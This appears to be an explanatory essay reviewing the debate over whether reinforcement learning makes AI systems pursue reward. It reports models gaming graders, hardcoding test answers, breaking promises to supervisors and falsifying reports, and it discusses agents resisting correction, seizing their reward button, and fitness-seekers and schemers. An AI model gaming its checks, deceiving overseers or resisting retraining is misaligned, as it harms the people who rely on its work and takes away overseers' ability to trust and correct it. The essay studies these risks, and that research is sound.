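Christiano argued that gradient descent should come to favour reward-seeking even without a lucky discovery, because once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Turner's example of the red goal, in which training favours reward, the goal and redness equally, assumes that the three always coincide. Christiano pointed out that rewards in practice almost never match the intended task that closely. If an automatic checker passes even 3% of faulty programs, an agent that tries to pass the checker will score slightly better than one that tries to write working code.

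Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, applied this to AI that learns from human ratings, which can nearly always do a little better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed that this matters if all else is equal, but thought other features of training could favour an agent that cares about the task. He also argued that an agent that came to care about the task early, while task and reward still went together, might protect that aim, much as the rubbish-collecting AI does. This is a reasonable account of how an agent could escape the pressure Christiano describes, but the agent would have to understand its own training quite early, and small mismatches between task and reward are present from the start.

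Leo Gao, also an alignment researcher, argued that agents could wirehead even if Turner is right that they will not value reward as such. The memory register that holds the reward is part of the world, so a policy might value a large number in that register for its own sake, and go on valuing it after someone disconnects the register from training. According to Gao, whether agents wirehead depends on how powerful the RL algorithm is, how easy wireheading is, and which policies the algorithm finds most readily.

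Gao also thinks people resist wireheading partly because the brain's reward circuitry is crude compared with the rest of the brain. It cannot anticipate an electrode and steer a person towards it. A learning algorithm with some ability to plan might come closer to steering an agent this way, and the agent would then have less protection than a person does.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected even to the narrower claim in Turner's 2023 note, because model-free training can produce a policy that plans. In Gwern's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. After training, a simple network always pulls the left lever, and if the experimenter swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. A network with memory, which receives its past rewards as input, fails perhaps five times after a swap and then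 changes levers, without any update to its parameters. The model-free training method has thus produced a network with something equivalent to a model of the levers.

A model-free training method does not guarantee a model-free policy, so Turner's note rules out less than it seems to. Gwern goes further and holds that people and language models do optimize reward. The lever example cannot show this, because the network has nothing to do except get reward and so never has to choose between reward and some other task.

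### Models that have read about reward

Language models weaken the comparison with people more directly. In 2022 Turner reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in RL to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent could hardly seek reward before knowing what it was. Children, for example, come to value friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text before RL begins, and some of that text is about reward and AIs that pursue it.

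In December 2025 Turner, posting as TurnTrout, withdrew the argument because RL can strengthen thoughts about reward in a model that already has them, by the same mechanism as in the pizza diner story. In the worked example, pretraining could raise the starting probability of the drug well above 0.001. Turner gave two other reasons for considering reward optimization more likely than in 2022. A model that has read that smart AIs pursue reward, and believes it is a smart AI, may pursue reward too. Developers could also probably build a reward optimizer deliberately and quite easily, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward.

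Turner still does not think that ordinary RL will produce a reward maximizer, and argues that the many reports of "reward hacking" in language models are not evidence against his view. The term covers two kinds of behaviour. Reward optimization is when an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. Specification gaming is when an AI finds an unintended way of scoring well, for example by hardcoding the expected test answers instead of writing a working program. Turner says that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about.

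*Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives another reason to separate cheating on a task from caring about reward. A model may cheat because training rewarded cheating, but it may also cheat for other reasons, such as a general persistence it learned from good rewards. Seeing a model edit a test file therefore doesn't show that it cares about reward, or even that its reward function was faulty.

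Several commenters on Turner's December essay accepted the distinction but doubted that it mattered much. One suggested that a model like OpenAI's o3 has the goal of solving the task, where "solving" is closer to passing the grader than to doing what the user had in mind. Such a model might never touch the reward register, but it would still tamper with test code because doing so counts as success. Another described an AI that had to make a function run quickly and instead made the timer report zero. On whether the timer was part of the reward mechanism or part of the task, a third commenter thought it was an input to the reward function, like a camera, but admitted there would be borderline cases.

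Turner's distinction holds in the clear cases. It lets him defend what he wrote in 2022, but it also means he was right about less. A reader who concluded from the drug example that trained agents will care about friends and dogs, or their equivalents, would not expect an agent that mainly cares about passing the grader.

### Many tasks, one habit

Turner's 2022 essay also gave a reason an agent might come to pursue reward, and it matters more for language models than for the robots he had in mind. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each specialized skill gets reinforcement only from its own task, while thinking about reward could get reinforcement from all of them. Turner added that this was not decisive, because training favours doing the rewarded activities just as strongly.

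*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay, turns the idea into a simple mathematical model. Each of the AI's attempts at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and each kind has some chance of success. Training makes the more successful kind more common, and the AI gets better at whichever kind it uses more. Progress in one environment also carries over to similar ones. In simulations, adding environments made reward-seeking more likely to dominate. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplied the number of environments needed for this by roughly the same factor.

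The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives the AI an advantage on average and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as specialized skills do. The essay also treats the two kinds of skill as independent, which its author calls probably quite unrealistic. Still, the model gives a specific reason why a chatbot trained on thousands of gradable tasks might turn out differently from a robot that only collects rubbish. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly describes "rich-get-richer" learning, in which the strategies a model happens to explore first can determine which ones it ends up with.

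### Tests on language models

Turner's main experimental evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study in which researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was obviously broken. This counts against a strong and general desire for reward in that model. It does not rule out an AI that works for reward without altering the mechanism, and Turner acknowledges that nobody knew how to test for that reliably. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

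Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way around part of this problem. Instead of asking a model why it acted, they changed what it believed about the grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs with mostly single quotes, the measure is roughly

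R(grader: single, leaders: double) − R(grader: double, leaders: single)

A positive result means the model favours the grader. The researchers report most of these gaps on a log-odds scale, so that changes still show up in styles the model already uses almost always or almost never. They had to set the grader against another authority because a helpful model might otherwise treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want. To check the method, they also trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

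They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader rose as RL went on, though the rise was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership.

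In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using the tool. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test that involved falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

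This bears on the disagreement between Byrnes and Cannell about whether knowing where the reward is can motivate a learner that has never collected it. Merely reading that the grader favored single quotes changed how the late snapshot wrote code. Shard theory can accommodate this result, since a long history of reward for passing graders should produce a shard focused on graders, which would respond to information about what they reward. But if the theory allows for this behavior, it gives much less reassurance than the drug example seemed to.

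Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one feature of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Turner is right that specification gaming and reward optimization are different, but training a model to game specifications may move it towards something like reward optimization.

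There is similar evidence from other models. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

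None of this shows that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, whether it wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Asking the model about its motives doesn't help much. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to almost any such question by reasoning at length about what its testers want it to think they want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also support similar aims, such as seeking influence through deployment.

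### Turner's predictions

Turner has made two predictions that experiments could refute. The first is that nobody will publish a credible result showing an RL-trained system that meets all of these conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. This behaviour emerged from standard RL, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
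3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The o3 result nearly meets the second condition but does not meet the other two. The 87% figure is not comparable with Turner's 70%, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task. It did not give up the task for reward or alter the reward signal. The third condition also makes the prediction harder to refute than it would be under Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which concerns only the choice between reward and task. A model that reliably chose reward over the task, but did not tamper with the reward mechanism or deceive anyone, would fit the definition without refuting the prediction.

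The second prediction concerns whether RL itself would be responsible. To refute it, a result would have to meet the conditions above, and researchers would have to show that the result came from RL alone. They could do so, for example, by reproducing it in a model that had read nothing about AI, which would be the closest match to the human case, or by showing that it persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AIs.

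## What the argument implies about the difficulty of alignment

If Turner and Pope are right that reinforcement usually produces agents that care about something other than reward, one old worry about alignment becomes much less serious. Alignment researchers have long looked for a safe outer objective, meaning a reward function that would still give good results if an extremely capable agent maximized it. Such a function is hard to find because most reward functions allow some absurd or horrible way of scoring very high. But a reward function doesn't need to be safe to maximize if the trained agent isn't trying to maximize it.

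### Choosing rewards for the values they grow

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to ask instead how to develop good thinking in the agent. On this view, a reward function is more like a series of lessons than a statement of what its designers want, so a function that would be disastrous as the agent's final goal might still train it well.

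Turner accepted a commenter's example as an illustration of his view. In the example, an AI gets reward whenever a person approves of what it did. Approval is dangerous as a final goal, since the AI could win it by deceiving people. But early in training the AI may earn approval mostly by being honest and kind, so reward strengthens those motives. Later it realises that a successful trick would also bring approval, and that the resulting reward would make it more inclined to trick people. Because it already cares about honesty, it avoids tricks, much as people avoid cocaine.

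Daniel Filan doubted this, arguing that training in a complicated environment should also reward trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would lead the AI towards subtle manipulation. Turner replied that bad experiences would refine the habit until the agent avoided experiments that would obviously damage its values. He gave himself as an example, since he is curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime. His reply is more convincing for crime than for manipulation, which can develop out of ordinary tact in steps too small to look like corruption.

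It is also unclear how well developers could plan the lessons. Turner admitted he had relatively little idea how to improve a reward function so that it improves the agent's thinking. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that we can expect rewarding lies to produce less honest agents without having a full theory. Turner agreed but doubted the more ambitious claim that using AI to strengthen human feedback would reliably give the agent better values.

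Pope is more optimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. In a 2023 reply, Pope used human value formation as evidence that alignment might be fairly easy, and put the chance of doom at about 5%. Pope also said on another podcast, AXRP, that anyone who wants to align AI with human values should study how people form them.

Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected people for genetic fitness and produced people who want ice cream, which their distant ancestors never tasted. Pope thinks this compares the wrong things. The genome corresponds to an AI's training code, and the connections in a person's brain correspond to the AI's learned parameters. Evolution shaped the genome, but each child learns its values afresh. Modern people like ice cream because they ate it and the taste triggered reward. They are new learners trained on new data,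 so their taste for ice cream doesn't show how an already trained AI will behave in a new situation. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though Pope accepts that this is not easy, especially when the reward function is itself a neural network whose details nobody knows.

Another of Yudkowsky's test cases is an AI that makes a cell-by-cell copy of a strawberry without destroying the world. Pope replies that no upbringing would give a child that single goal, so the test demands a process unlike the one that produces human values. Pope would start with broad values that people have demonstrated many times in writing, such as helpfulness. Pope also doesn't think an aligned AI has to be incorruptible. Torture or starvation could make anyone behave badly, but people try to avoid both, and an AI that knew its own weak points could try to avoid situations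 that would corrupt it.

A commenter's objection to Yudkowsky's ice cream example is also a problem for Pope. Equal parts of honey and animal fat are about 41% sugar and 50% fat, compared with roughly 20% and 10% for ice cream. Early humans had both ingredients, yet people prefer ice cream. Someone defending the example conceded the point but replied that this made the outcome even harder to predict. That seems right. Pope's account explains the taste for ice cream after the fact, but a developer choosing rewards would have to predict it.

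### Protecting the wrong values

In the comments under his essay, Turner grants that an AI that can avoid wireheading may still have bad values. A footnote by Pope in the same essay makes this more worrying. Pope expects that an AI might well seize its reward button to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values in ways the AI would not endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but people would lose control of the button either way.

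In the drug argument, a parent refuses heroin because addiction would change what they care about. Retraining would change what an AI cares about, so an AI with bad values has the same reason to resist correction. Developers could try to teach an AI to value being correctable, but they would have to succeed before it became able to resist.

In a debate about another of Turner's essays, a commenter suggested that two faults might sometimes cancel out. The reward function might give a very high score for hacking the computer's memory, but an agent that had learned to care about something else might never try it. A critic answered that learning to care about something else does nothing to select good values, just as a navigation failure on the way to the Moon doesn't make a rocket likely to land on Mars. The commenter had claimed only that the second fault could prevent one kind of failure,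 and the drug example supports no more than that.

### How rare is rare enough?

Gray and Turner drew opposite conclusions from the fact that some people become addicted to heroin. Gray found this alarming and also expected that someone could design a training schedule that made an AI care more about reward, and would try it. Turner answered that if people vary widely in their attraction to heroin, developers who knew what they were doing could reduce the same tendency in AI to a negligible level with "relatively few bits of optimization". Each bit is a choice that halves the number of candidates.

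Suppose, for illustration, that susceptibility follows a bell curve and the most susceptible 2% of people would become addicted. About one candidate in 44 is at least two standard deviations less susceptible than average, so finding one takes about 5.5 bits of information. If developers could use such candidates to move the whole curve down by two standard deviations, the share above the old threshold would fall from 2% to about 1 in 40,000.

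Turner's arithmetic can work, but it depends on measuring susceptibility without first causing the addiction. It also assumes that people differ in something that training can change. The fact that some soldiers gave up heroin after Vietnam suggests that much of the difference comes from people's circumstances. Developers can control an AI's circumstances too, such as by keeping the button out of its reach, but this gets harder as the AI becomes more capable.

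Gray's inference also requires that one failure would be very harmful or that there are many chances to fail, since a small risk is alarming only in those cases. At a risk of 1 in 40,000, a hundred thousand independent chances would produce at least one failure about 92% of the time. But copies of a single AI are not independent, and might nearly all resist or nearly all give in. One failure by a superintelligence could be irreversible, so Gray's caution seems the better guide in that case until someone can show that the measurements work.

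### Wanting the button pressed

The agent that loves its red button may leave the wire alone, as Byrnes argues, but it could still be dangerous. He expects RL agents to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward. Such an agent would probably take control of the button if it could, and might harm anyone who got in its way.

According to Byrnes, nobody has a reward function that would keep a superintelligent RL agent from trying to kill its programmers and users. He still guesses that a solution exists, partly because some very clever and ambitious people have good values. Pope relies on similar evidence, but Byrnes puts more weight on the inborn reward function. An AI brought up like a person, but without anything like people's drive to be admired, could turn out quite differently. Pope's advice not to reward bad actions doesn't cover how to build such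 drives.

Byrnes's warning is about future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from RL. Today's language models get much of theirs from imitating human writing, so Pope's optimism is better supported for them. How long that remains true will depend partly on how much RL training developers add.

### Diamonds and reflection

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how training might produce an AI that cares about diamonds, which are much simpler to specify than human welfare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. Soares argued that rewarding a robot for finding diamonds would not make it intelligent, so developers would have to add tasks that required thought. Those tasks would build up other motives, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.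 Even the motives that came from the diamond rewards might be about glittering things, stylishly cut stones or being near a diamond.

Turner asked why the AI would have these motives instead of a diamond-shard when it could have both. He agreed that the right shard might fail to form, and called this one of the main ways he expected the plan to fail. But he thought fairly simple changes to training would plausibly fix the problem, and he regarded it as an open research question rather than the fatal flaw Soares saw. He added a note that the story was never meant to produce an AI that maximizes only diamonds, which he considers extremely hard and unnatural.

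The note answers part of the criticism, since an AI with a few stray interests might still make plenty of diamonds, but it doesn't answer Soares's argument about reflection. Many people who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or decide that their squeamishness about killing at close range was a mistake. An AI with many shards would face such conflicts as it grew more capable, and Soares saw nothing in Turner's plan to ensure it would resolve them in favor of diamonds.

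Even people who refuse to wirehead might change their minds on reflection. A commenter in discussion with Byrnes found it quite plausible that people would eventually want to wirehead, once they were sure of their values and had nothing to lose. Byrnes found it hard to believe that reflection would make him content with a future without friendship or compassion. Neither could point to anyone who had finished reflecting, and the people who refuse cocaine today haven't finished either.

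### Agents that want a good score

An AI might also avoid wireheading because its goal differs only slightly from reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes a family of such agents. One seeks a high reward for the whole task, another seeks only reinforcement for its current action, and a third, an influence-seeker, seeks to be the AI the company deploys, even if that means giving up reward now.

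*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025, explains why training might not tell such goals apart. A motive gains influence when the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Three kinds of agent can do about equally well by this standard:

- a fitness-seeker, which wants to be selected or wants something very close to it, such as reward;
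- a schemer, which wants to be selected so that it can later pursue some long-term goal;
- an agent with a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour.

Turner and Pope's picture of many context-dependent shards fits the patchwork best. Such an agent is at a disadvantage in unfamiliar training tasks. There, an AI may know what would score well before it has any specific motive to do it, so training strengthens whichever general motive makes it act on that knowledge. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a patchwork may be enough. The motives that developers intended are also at a disadvantage whenever the reward doesn't quite match the task, as Christiano pointed out. They could still survive, since training doesn't push behaviour all the way to the optimum and the habits an AI brings from pretraining also matter.

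Redwood describes an "honest test" for catching reward-seekers. Developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even knowing that the developers would then retrain it. An influence-seeker would refuse so that it could stay in use. If developers keep training against the AIs that accept, they may end up with influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that have learned to distrust the offer. This is a serious problem for Turner's proposal to reduce the heroin tendency through training, because training can only select against the cases that developers detect.

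Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are safer than classic schemers because their goals often take few resources to satisfy and differ from one copy to another. It also argues that they would still pose an enormous risk once they are far more capable than people, since seizing control would eventually be the most reliable way to secure a good score. A fitness-seeker could pass every test for wireheading and still be about as dangerous as a pure reward optimizer.

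### If reward were the goal

If Turner is wrong about reward, some of the difficulty of alignment would go away and some would move elsewhere. He notes that an RL algorithm that reliably produced reward optimizers would, at least in a literal sense, solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained agent to pursue the objective used to train it. Developers would know what goal the AI was pursuing. A commenter on his December 2025 essay pointed out that developers could then worry less about unpredictable learned values but would need to put more effort into securing the reward function.

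Developers could also bargain with an AI whose goal they know. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger, an evolved drive that a cheap meal can satisfy. Developers could give a reward-seeker the reward it wants for as long as it appears to behave safely. They could not make a similar offer to an AI with a mix of unknown values, because they would not know what to offer.

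A strong reward optimizer that could reach the stored reward number would overwrite it and ignore the task. After release there might be no reward signal at all, which would make the optimizer's behaviour hard to predict. Developers would have to keep the reward mechanism secure against an agent that might become cleverer than they are. If Turner is right, they can worry less about the agent attacking the mechanism to get reward, but they have to find out what goals it has instead. Watching it in training may not be enough, because AIs that behave identically in training can behave very differently once people are using them, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses.
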